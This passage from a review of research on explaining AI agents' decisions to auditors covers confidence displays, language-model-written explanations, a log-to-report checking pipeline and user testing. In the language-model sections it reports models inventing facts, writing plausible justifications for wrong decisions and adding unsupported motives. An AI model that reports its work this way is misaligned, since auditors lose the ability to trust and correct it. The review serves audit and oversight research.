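| Coloured map | 63.2% | – | – |
| None | 55.0% | 37.5% | 34.4% |

On the grid, the qualitative explanations were significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the figures. Each group had only about 20 people, and the lead over the figures amounts to four people. In the complex game, the qualitative group did significantly better than both other groups. It also made fewer mistakes when ordering the factors that mattered most to the agent. The three groups gave their explanations similar ratings on almost every question, so ratings alone would not have shown most of the benefit.

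These results are stronger than rankings or ratings because people had to use what they had read, but they do not show that words work better than numbers. The averages of 9.84 and 9.66 show which path the agent prefers on one map but would not help on the next. The qualitative text names the blue obstacles, which were also dangerous on the later maps. In the complex game, the text listed the agent's next priorities, which is close to what participants then had to predict. Alabdulkarim and colleagues say that they tested the content of explanations and did not compare styles of wording.

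For the delivery robot, the equivalent comparison would be between "Route A costs $15 and route B costs $17" and "Route B has more clutter to bump into". Someone who has to predict the robot's choice in another corridor needs to know about the clutter. "Route B has 0.4 more expected collisions because of clutter" would give both the cause and a figure, but neither experiment tested this kind of explanation.

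The qualitative text also has weaknesses in an audit. It doesn't show when a decision was close, because "feels safer" could describe paths that score 9.84 and 9.66 or paths that score 9.84 and 2. The influence models are also approximations. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined them to predict the agent's actions, the predictions were right 72 per cent of the time on the grid and 73 per cent in the complex game. On the grid, agreement rose to 83 per cent where the influences were stronger, and above 90 per cent where they were stronger still. An auditor would need to know which of these situations an explanation came from.

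Some readers filled gaps in the explanations with their own ideas. One participant in the complex game decided that the grey ducks on the map were "evil robot ducks". An auditor who fills such a gap by inventing a motive for an agent may stop looking for the real cause.

### Confidence in AI output

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover a simpler kind of statement, one about how confident an AI system is in its answer. Confidence is easy to express in both words and numbers, though it is not a reason for a decision.

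In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one right or wrong chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some participants also saw a label of high or low confidence, and others saw a confidence figure of 85 or 30 per cent. Other groups saw different designs, including some with sources, or no indicator at all.

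People trusted the chatbot slightly more with the labels than with the percentages, by about 0.13 standard deviations. Their ratings of the answer's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats. High confidence raised these ratings only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and this effect did not differ significantly between formats. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

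This experiment comes close to testing the format alone, since both versions appeared with the same answers. But the experimenters assigned high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers, so neither format could help anyone detect an error. They also measured only participants' impressions. An accurate percentage might still be more useful than a label when the reader has to decide which answers to check.

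In interviews with eight people before the experiment, most preferred percentages because these seemed more exact, but they disagreed about what the percentages meant. Some thought a figure gave the chance that the answer was correct, and others thought it gave the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the source. One person took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer. A reader who believes this has less reason to check, so the writer has to specify what the figure measures instead of writing only "78% confident".

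Even a well-understood figure may not improve decisions. A study by He and Buijsman used analogies to explain the stated accuracy of a system that predicted loan outcomes. The analogies made the figure easier to understand, but people did not rely on the system more appropriately. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted recommendations with high confidence scores more often than those with low scores. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In other work the paper reviews, people accepted fewer answers when the answers were hedged in words, but were no more accurate.

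More detailed information about uncertainty can also have unwanted effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people who saw the uncertainty of individual tokens (words or parts of words) agreed with a language model more often but were no better at detecting its errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations within an answer made people click on fewer links and search the web less. An auditor with a detailed display might similarly rely on it instead of opening the original log.

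Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people judged the overall accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

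Adding an explanation does not always make people more confident. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people who read an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation. Their confidence in their own decisions was nearly the same in all three groups, between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations and measured confidence in the model's answers, so the two results don't conflict.

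In experiments that compare explanations with and without numbers, the version with numbers is usually longer. If readers trust it more, the extra length might be the reason.

There is also evidence that a language model can be less reliable when it states its confidence as a number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports a test in which a model should have been uncertain. It expressed certainty in 14 per cent of cases when it answered in words, and in 80 per cent when it had to choose a number, usually by giving the top score of 5. The delivery robot's figure of 0.4 fewer expected collisions is different because it comes from the calculation that determined the route. An auditor who reads "85 per cent" in the log of a language-model agent therefore needs to know whether a program calculated the figure or the model simply wrote it.

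### Precision with the facts held constant

None of the experiments with agents varies only the precision of an explanation. Wang and colleagues compared a probability with sensor readings, Ehsan and colleagues compared bare Q-values with sentences, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues compared total values with named causes. In each case, people who read the words got different facts from people who read the numbers. Alabdulkarim and colleagues mention preliminary work suggesting that changes in wording alone may not matter much, but call for more research.

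Other fields offer some evidence that the choice between words and numbers can itself affect readers. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) distinguishes two problems with verbal probabilities: people may translate a phrase into the wrong number, or they may translate it correctly but react to it differently than they would to the number. Even without mistranslation, verbal probabilities led people to value uncertain options less at medium and high likelihoods, and to respond less rationally at high ones. This supports using numbers where a text has to be neutral, as in an audit. But choosing between uncertain options is a different task from checking whether an agent weighed time against collisions correctly.

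*Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key* (Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes, 2025) directly compares numerical and verbal explanations, with error detection as one of its concerns. But the AI system it studies is a classification algorithm, so the explanations do not have to justify a series of actions with later consequences.

An experiment comparing figures with words can't hold all the information constant, because an exact figure always adds the size of the difference. It can keep the choice of attributes, their order and the rejected alternative the same. If the figures then helped, the benefit would come partly from the extra information, which designers also add when they print figures.

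Auditors obviously can't spot a wrong collision price in a text that leaves out the figures. An experiment is needed to find out how many would notice the wrong price if the text included it, and whether the added figures would make them slower or less accurate on a simpler question, such as which route is safer.

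## Using a language model to write the explanation

A designer can also give the decision record to a language model and ask it for an explanation. The model needs no rewrite rules or vocabulary table, so it could describe a route that is better on all three attributes, which the two-route grammar cannot do. It can also answer follow-up questions. But an auditor can no longer trace each clause to a rule and a field. A clause may come from the record, the instructions in the prompt or associations the model learned in training, and the auditor cannot tell which.

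### What the model adds and what it may invent

When the record is long, the main benefit of a language model is that it can select the relevant entries. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated rescue team in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The list of conditions behind one of the engineer's moves has 32 entries, most of them as unhelpful as "engineer is not in room (3, 3)". A human expert's explanation of the move uses only one entry, the rubble in room (2, 2), and adds that the engineer is probably going there to remove it. The prompt includes this explanation as an example for the language model to imitate. A grammar would need an explicit rule to select that piece of rubble.

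A language model can also guess the wrong purpose. In another test, GPT-4 had to explain moves that fitted two strategies, clearing rubble on sight or exploring every room first. When the agent was exploring, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases if it had the list of conditions. Without the list it was never right, even when given examples of the agent's earlier moves. It assumed that an agent in a rescue task would put rescue first. A model that explains the delivery robot's decisions could similarly assume that the robot avoids clutter to protect people, although the record contains only a penalty for each collision.

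A language model may also invent facts when its prompt lacks information. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), a model explaining film recommendations made up a viewing history or a favourite genre when the prompt contained nothing about the user's preferences. A larger and a smaller model did the same.

Language models will also justify wrong decisions. *Who Does What?* (2026) reports that models wrote explanations for both accurate and inaccurate predictions, and that the explanations for opposite decisions often had similar wording. If a fault sent the delivery robot down route B, a model could write a justification for that choice too, because unless a designer adds one, it lacks the grammar's condition on total cost.

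Switching to a more capable model may not make the explanations more faithful. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) compared the features that drove language models' decisions with the features their explanations emphasised. The models' accuracy at the task was largely unrelated to how well the two matched.

### Raw log, checked record or rewritten template

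How much a model can get wrong depends on what it receives.

| The model receives | The model has to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The raw log | Find the facts, judge which matter and word them | An error at any stage, with only the log to check against |
| A checked record | Choose among the facts and word them | An added reason or a distorted comparison |
| A finished template text | Reword it | A lost qualification or a changed meaning |

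*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) tests the rewriting approach on a robot that inspects computer parts with a human partner. Logical rules compare two runs of the task by cost, duration and number of steps, and label each value typical or atypical. A program turns the results into accurate but long-winded text, which a language model then rewrites. The rewritten versions were shorter and scored better on a readability formula, and an automatic measure of similarity indicated that they kept the meaning.

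That measure gives an auditor limited assurance, because "route A has fewer collisions" and "route A has more collisions" differ by one word. Rewriting also achieves little when the original is short. A model might turn the grammar's sentence into "Route A is 5 minutes slower and passes 2 more offices, but the robot chose it for its 0.4 fewer expected collisions", which is hardly better. Rewriting is more useful for a page-long text.

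### From a log to a checked report

Many agents leave only a log, so someone has to build the record first. Vineis and colleagues build it with a pipeline that uses a language model for reading and writing, and ordinary code for much of the checking in between.

Suppose a language-model agent has to find the cheaper of the two routes. It looks up the travel times and the offices on each route in the building's map service. It never looks up the collisions, but still answers that route A is cheaper. The pipeline would process its log in six steps:

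1. A program converts the log into a standard sequence of steps. It separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
2. The pipeline divides the user's goal into requirements that it can assess one at a time, such as "find the expected collisions on route B".
3. At each step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent is treating as settled, judging by its next action. This is the agent's commitment. The model also proposes evidence for each requirement, which is internal if it comes from the agent's own text and external if it comes from a tool. Every proposal needs a pointer to a specific part of the log.
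4. Fixed checks discard proposals whose pointers lead nowhere or to the wrong kind of entry. An optional further check tests whether the cited text supports the requirement.
5. A program compares commitments with evidence and labels each requirement.
6. A language model, called the narrator, writes an explanation of each step and a short summary. It may refer only to items in the resulting report.

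There are eight possible labels:

| Agent treats it as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

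Vineis and colleagues count the first four as consistent behaviour and the last four as mismatches. In the example, the travel times are externally grounded and the collisions are ungrounded, so the narrator should report that the agent chose route A without having any collision figures. An auditor would need that sentence most, but a model that summarised the raw log could easily leave it out.

Readers should trust the "self grounded" label less than the table suggests. If the agent had written "route B probably has about 0.5 expected collisions" in its notes without looking it up, the pipeline could count the note as internal evidence and treat the requirement as properly settled. A version of the pipeline for audits should flag any requirement supported only by the agent's notes. The pipeline also does not check whether the agent's final answer is correct, and it cannot recover anything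 missing from the log.

### How well the pipeline worked

Vineis and colleagues tested the pipeline on 548 logs from three agents that answered questions, two of which could use tools such as web search and a calculator. They compared it with direct prompting, in which the same language model read the raw log and wrote the explanation in a single step. Each method had up to 20 attempts per log. Direct prompting failed to produce an explanation for 99 logs (18 per cent), while the full pipeline produced one for every log.

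Part of this gap arose because some logs were too long for the free version of the model, which accepted about 250,000 tokens. A model that accepted longer inputs might have failed less often. All but six of the failures came from the harder of the two question sets, where direct prompting failed on 93 of 348 logs.

To measure accuracy, human annotators built reference reports from 32 of the logs, using the pipeline's format. The fidelity score is the share of requirement entries in the reference that a generated report reproduces without error. The pipeline's reports averaged 0.816. When the language model filled in the same format directly from the log, its reports averaged 0.061, and 74 per cent of them scored zero.

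One wrong pointer made a whole entry count as an error, so a score of 0.061 does not mean that 94 per cent of the statements were false. By the same standard, almost a fifth of the entries in the pipeline's reports were missing or wrong in some respect. The pipeline's score fell to 0.644 for the one agent whose logs came from an outside collection. An auditor should therefore treat such a report as a good index to the log, and follow the pointers before relying on an important entry.

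People then rated the finished explanations. A third version gave the pipeline's narrator a report that the language model had written directly, to show how much the checked report contributed.

| Source of the explanation | At least partly faithful to the log | Complete | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Same narrator, unchecked report | 87% | 48% | 55% |
| Direct prompting | 54% | 73% | 31% |

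These figures leave out the six logs for which direct prompting produced nothing, so they slightly overstate its performance. Raters judged 73 per cent of its explanations complete but 46 per cent unfaithful to the log, so an explanation can seem complete and still misreport what happened.

The version with the unchecked report failed differently. Raters judged 90 per cent of its explanations at least partly faithful to the report, but fewer than half complete. The narrator had described a poor report fairly accurately, much as a grammar would describe the delivery robot's outdated map.

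The logs came from only 12 questions, but the differences between the full pipeline and direct prompting were large enough to be significant on every criterion. The raters judged the quality of the texts but did not have to predict what an agent would do, find a fault in its work or decide whether its answer deserved approval, so the study did not test comprehension.

### Comparisons with templates

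None of those versions used a template. Zhang and colleagues have compared language models with templates in three studies of the rescue team. They first train a decision tree to imitate the agent. For a given situation, they follow the tree's branches to get a list of conditions that lead to the action, like the one with 32 entries. The template prints this list, while the language model writes an explanation from it.

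Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, showed 32 people pairs of explanations and asked which was more helpful. Participants significantly preferred the language model's text to the template's, and did not prefer a human expert's text to the model's. In another 2023 paper, *Understanding Your Agent*, they found the same with 40 people and 1,106 answers.

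In the second study, the model also wrote explanations from samples of the agent's past moves instead of from the list of conditions. Half of these contained an invented fact or faulty reasoning. Participants liked the flawed ones about as much as the sound ones, even though they could see what the agent did next.

Unlike those two studies, the 2025 study tested whether the explanations were useful. Its 29 participants watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. They were significantly more accurate with the language model's text than with the template's. The size of the benefit is unclear because the odds of a correct prediction are 18 times as high in the paper's main text but 4 times as high in its appendix. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the model's text and the expert's, though a study this small could have missed a difference.

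How much participants liked an explanation was a poor guide to how useful it was. They liked the explanations based on past moves about as much as those based on the list of conditions, but predicted far less accurately with them. They preferred the expert's explanations to the model's, but did not predict significantly better with them. In interviews, some participants said they had preferred an explanation, or rated it equally, even though they knew it did not fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of some other agent.

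The study also asked participants to mark false statements, but their marks had no significant relation to the actual errors. Auditors have more expertise and more time, but a designer should not count on them to notice fabrications without help.

This is encouraging evidence for language models, but the template was a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues included it as a lower bound on quality, and it printed every condition, including the rooms with nobody in them. The language model both selected and worded the facts, so the study cannot show which of these helped. A template with a good rule for selecting facts might have done much better.

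Their method also leaves a gap for auditors, because the decision tree only imitates the agent. The tree chose the same action as the agent 83 to 100 per cent of the time in the rescue task, but only about 75 to 78 per cent in two other games. To avoid explaining the wrong action, the system produces an explanation only when the two agree. An auditor would therefore get no text for the other moves, which could well include a rare fault. Even when the actions match, the agent's reasons may differ from the tree's.

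A larger study found that people liked the language model's explanations more but performed about the same. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon. They could choose from 19 activities, each worth some points, but the afternoon had time for only some of them. A planning program worked out which activities conflicted. Of the participants, 65 chose questions from a fixed list and got answers built from templates. The other 66 could type their own questions or pick suggested ones, and a language model translated between them and the planning program.

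| Result | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Time taken | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

People in the language-model group rated the explanations significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task easier. The difference in scores was not significant, and individual scores varied so much that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 2.

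Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, but motivation may explain both. This group also had a different screen and could ask about several activities at once, so wording was not the only difference between the groups. A manual review found that the model had interpreted 91 of 100 questions correctly. Nobody checked whether its summaries of the answers were accurate, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

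Readers do not always prefer explanations written by a language model. Love and colleagues cite a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of a robot less understandable and less trustworthy than templated ones. By contrast, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding model-written text to charts about AI systems raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on a five-point scale.

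### Checking the text against the record

Suppose a language model receives the record of the two routes and writes:

> To protect staff at the busy loading bay on route B, the robot took route A, which has 80 per cent fewer expected collisions and takes only 5 minutes longer.

This reads more smoothly than the grammar's sentence, and every figure in it is correct, so a program that only compared numbers would approve it. The program would find the invented reason if it had to match every claim to the record.

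| Claim in the text | Entry in the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot took route A | Chosen route: A | Correct |
| 80 per cent fewer expected collisions | 0.1 against 0.5 | Correct |
| 5 minutes longer | 12 minutes against 7 | Correct |
| "Only" 5 minutes | No cut-off for a small delay | Unsupported |
| A busy loading bay on route B | None | Invented |
| The purpose was to protect staff | $20 a collision, with no purpose given | Invented |
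| Nothing about offices | 2 offices against 0 | Omitted |

The designer can automate this check by having the model return its text as a list of claims, each with the name of the field that supports it. These pointers come from the pipeline of Vineis and colleagues, but here they apply to the finished sentence, where the narrator could still introduce an error. The claim about the loading bay fails because no field mentions one.

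An unsupported claim that the robot is protecting staff is harder to catch, because the model could cite the collision field, which does exist. A second language model could check whether the field supports the claim, but it might also assume that robots avoid collisions to protect people. For an audit text, a closed list of permitted reasons is safer. For the two routes, the list would contain the three attributes, their weights and the totals.

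A complete procedure could work like this:

1. Before calling the model, test whether the chosen action had the lowest cost. If it did not, print the grammar's sentence for that case and do not ask the model for a justification.
2. Mark empty fields as "not recorded", and tell the model to report them that way.
3. Have the model write field names where figures belong, and let a program insert the figures.
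4. Check the direction of every comparison, such as "fewer" or "slower", against the values.
5. Reject any cause or purpose that is not on the permitted list, and any word such as "only" or "safe" that has no agreed cut-off.
6. Check that the text mentions every attribute the audit standard requires.
7. If the text fails, ask for another. After three failures, print the grammar's sentence instead.

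For the two routes, an acceptable result would be:

> The robot took route A because it has 80 per cent fewer expected collisions than route B (0.1 against 0.5), although it takes 5 minutes longer and passes 2 more offices.

Under all these restrictions, the model writes almost the same sentence as the grammar, so it is hardly worth the effort for a record with three attributes. It is more useful when the record has dozens of entries, or when auditors want to ask questions in their own words.

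The auditor should see the record next to the explanation, with a note that a language model wrote the explanation. Anyone who wonders about the loading bay can then see that the record has no row about it. The organisation should also store the exact text, the prompt and the model version with the record, because a model may word the same facts differently next time.

Designers can test the whole system before any auditor uses it by changing one fact and checking whether the explanation changes to match. Love and colleagues tested their rule-based method this way, changing one variable at a time. In all 883 cases where the simulated robot then behaved differently, the method's explanations included the changed variable. But the method could offer up to 37 explanations for one event, which made it easier to include the variable than it would be in the single sentence an auditor usually reads.

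For the delivery robot, a tester could lower the expected collisions on route B from 0.5 to 0.2. The robot should then take route B, so the explanation should give time and offices as the advantages and 0.1 more expected collisions as the drawback. If the text still mentions protecting staff, the model is relying on its own assumptions about robots' goals.

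## Why comprehension has to be tested with people

Checking an explanation against the decision record can show that it is accurate, but not that an auditor will understand it. Suppose two auditors read "Route A has 0.4 fewer expected collisions." One correctly reads the figure as an average over many trips, and the other mistakes it for a drop in the chance of a collision. Because one auditor can understand a text that another misreads, no property of the text alone, such as its length, grammar or faithfulness, can show whether an auditor will understand it.

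Some properties make comprehension more likely. Short sentences probably help most readers, but we only know how much they help, and whom, if someone has measured it with people. As Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*, faithfulness is necessary in most cases but insufficient, because an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to be useful. An auditor can also fully understand a false explanation, so a test with readers can't replace checking the explanation against the record.

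People who write an explanation are poor judges of its clarity because they already know what it means. A designer who has seen the table for the two routes will think of 0.1 and 0.5 when reading "fewer expected collisions", and cannot easily read the phrase as a newcomer would. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that researchers often treat an explanation as obviously clear because it is short or in plain language. They compare an explanation to a signal, which the sender cannot assume has arrived until someone confirms it. They also cite earlier research in which experts greatly overestimated their understanding of methods they had helped to design.

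Three studies compared readers' impressions with their performance and found that the two often differed. Asking readers whether they understood, as Wang and colleagues did in their scout robot study, may therefore not show whether they did.

### Readers who only feel that they understand

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats dots while being chased by ghosts. Each agent pursued one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and the ghosts they make vulnerable, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. The researchers showed 100 people moments from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing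 would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 2.98 | 3.23 |

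People scored clearly above chance on every goal only with the video. With the text and chart, they did well on just one goal, losing a life (50.5 per cent). It was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could identify it from the minus sign alone.

The sentence about the next action is closest to what an auditor usually reads. People felt it helped them understand the agent's goal almost as well as the video did, but they identified the goal only about half as often with the sentence. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, and only about 28 per cent of those were right. Of their 48 most confident answers, 21 per cent were right. With the video, confidence was a better guide to accuracy, which rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones.

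A single action may not reveal a goal, so the low accuracy does not mean that the sentence was badly written. The problem for an audit is that readers did not notice how little they had learned from it. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and that the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. Careless answers may have lowered the accuracy figures.

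Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation, and no explanation, in a study of 286 people. Participants read short stories about imaginary people and answered 14 multiple-choice questions that required common sense. An agent suggested an answer to each question, and five of its suggestions were wrong. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and each one supported the agent's suggestion even when it was wrong. Afterwards, participants rated the explanations on 30 statements, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning."

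These ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with trust in the agent but only 0.15 with the number of correct answers, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. The ratings therefore account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy rankings. The experiment gives little support for Silva and colleagues' conclusion that explainability improves performance. They randomly assigned people to different kinds of explanation, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who found the agent easy to understand may have scored slightly higher for other reasons.

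Participants did rate the kinds of explanation differently. The average rating was 145 points for a table of probabilities for each answer and 177 for a description of how the situation would have to change for the second most likely answer to be right. A designer who had seen only the ratings would have dropped the table, although there was no sign that it made people less accurate. But each group had only about 36 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The questions also tested whether people could find the right answer with the agent's help, not whether they understood how the agent reached its suggestion.

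Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested understanding more directly. They suspected an illusion of explanatory depth, a bias described by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil in 2002, in which people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it or use what they know. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with an AI model's estimate of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. Red and blue shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. The researchers supervised 40 people by video call, and another 107 took part online without supervision. All rated their understanding of the model several times on a seven-point scale.

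| Stage | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the estimates without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model in their own words | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions about what the model would predict. The unsupervised group averaged 2.66 correct answers and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Both groups had learned something, but much less than they thought. By the end, the unsupervised group rated its understanding lower than it had before seeing any explanations.

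A poor test result might lower anyone's opinion of their understanding, so the final drop could partly reflect disappointment. The test scores are stronger evidence, because they show how little people could do while they still felt they understood. Having to describe the model made 48 per cent of the supervised group lower their rating, compared with 25 per cent of the unsupervised group, who spent less time on the task. An auditor with many decisions to review may behave more like the unsupervised group.

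The participants in these studies were not auditors, and auditors might judge their own understanding more accurately. But that needs to be tested, especially since some experts misjudged methods they had helped to design.

### How few studies involve readers

Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to find out how often researchers test explanations on people. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Only 253 mentioned something like a "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest had tested their method with people, which is 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

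This figure is almost certainly too low. A paper counted only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The word "study" was not on the list, so a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study" would not match. The search would also have missed the paper by Chromik and colleagues, who tested 147 people, because its title and abstract contain no matching phrase.

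Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7 per cent of papers would include tests with people. Other surveys suggest a higher share, though still a minority. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. When they compared a sample of 25 of its answers with their own, 88 per cent matched. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues. Towers and colleagues cite one by Milani and colleagues on agents that learn by trial and error.

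| Survey | Papers | Share that tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable AI | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three conferences in 2023 and 2024 | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading AI conferences | about 20% |
| Milani and colleagues | 74 on explaining learning agents | 22% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues did not include conferences on human-computer interaction, where tests with people are more common. At the conferences they covered, 56 per cent of papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness (whether an explanation matches the model), five times the share with user studies. Researchers in machine learning therefore check faithfulness far more often than they check whether people understand the explanation.

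Many of the tests that do take place are weak. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 607 papers with user studies, which is further evidence that Suh and colleagues missed many such papers. Most of the studies lacked features such as a baseline for comparison, a placebo explanation or a discussion of limitations, and their participants and settings bore little resemblance to real ones. Suh and colleagues noticed similar problems in their 128 papers. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some studies merely asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable.

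A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but gives the reader no information, such as "The robot took route A because its planner selected route A." It is useful because people respond to being given a reason, whatever its content. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes a study in which people were more willing to comply with a request that came with a reason, even a meaningless one. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation will satisfy people more than none, unless it is obviously false.

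Placebo explanations can affect performance too. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI system's help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the system raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. Without the random highlights for comparison, a researcher would have credited the whole improvement to the explanation's content.

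### Substitutes for human readers

Readability formulas are the oldest substitute for testing with readers. The widely used Flesch-Kincaid formula uses sentence length and the number of syllables per word to estimate the school grade needed to read a text. It doesn't measure meaning, so swapping "route A" and "route B" in an explanation would make the explanation false without changing its score.

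*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings. Six of the eight formulas were below 0.3, and the best reached 0.37. In one example, people rated a summary about a lung disease 4.05 out of 5 for ease of reading, while most formulas placed it at college level or above. The formulas penalised the summary's medical terms and did not account for the fact that it defined them.

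Cachola and colleagues tested five language models as judges, and all five came closer to people's ratings than any formula did. The best had a correlation of 0.56 with those ratings. These models were fairly small by current standards, so newer ones may agree with people more closely. But they would still be predicting how easy people find a text, and the experiments by Towers, Silva and Chromik show how little this can reveal about comprehension.

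Some researchers calculate how well explanations are understood without testing them on readers. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) reports that written explanations lead to more efficient comprehension than spoken ones. Efficiency here is the information a user retains divided by the mental effort required, which depends on the explanation's length and complexity. The researchers used 360 artificial cases instead of real users and chose the values that determine effort, so the result largely follows from their assumptions. They leave estimating these values with real people to future work.

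A more serious alternative is to have a language model take the test in place of a person. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 models adapted versions of five human studies. They do not expect the models to get the same scores as people, only to rank the explanations in the same order. They compare this to two faulty thermometers that can still tell which of two rooms is warmer. The order is guaranteed to be right if

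|error for explanation 1 − error for explanation 2| < |difference between people's average scores|

where each error is the model's average score minus the average score of people who read the same explanation.

One of the original studies taught people to predict blood alcohol levels. People given explanations of how different facts would have changed the result got 63.6 per cent right, and those given explanations of causes got 61.4 per cent. If a model scored 10 points higher than people with each kind of explanation, its scores would put the two kinds in the correct order. But if it scored 7 points higher with the first kind and 10 points higher with the second, its scores would be 70.6 and 71.4, and the order would be reversed.

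All 14 language models tended to agree with people across the five studies, but agreement was weaker when the task was to improve an AI model. Seventy healthcare professionals had each done that task using one of three sets of explanations. Twelve of the language models ranked the sets in broadly the same order as the professionals' results, but only five did so reliably when the researchers resampled their answers. With only three sets to rank, even a random order agrees to some extent half the time.

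This method is especially risky for choosing between exact numbers and qualitative differences. The argument for it depends on the explanations differing in structure, but "0.4 fewer expected collisions" and "fewer expected collisions" differ only by the figure 0.4. If the effect on people is small, even a small inconsistency in the model's errors could reverse the result. A language model can also interpret expected numbers, so it might correctly interpret a text that many auditors would misread.

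Experiments outside explainable AI give further reason for caution about simulated participants. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) describes a test in which 10 language models simulated the participants in 12 published experiments. The simulated effect sizes showed limited agreement with those in people, and the agreement varied with how researchers set up the models. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared 30 people with simulated participants based on GPT-4o, an older model. They found hints of bias and a lack of depth that prevented an accurate simulation, but they do not treat their results as settling whether the method works.

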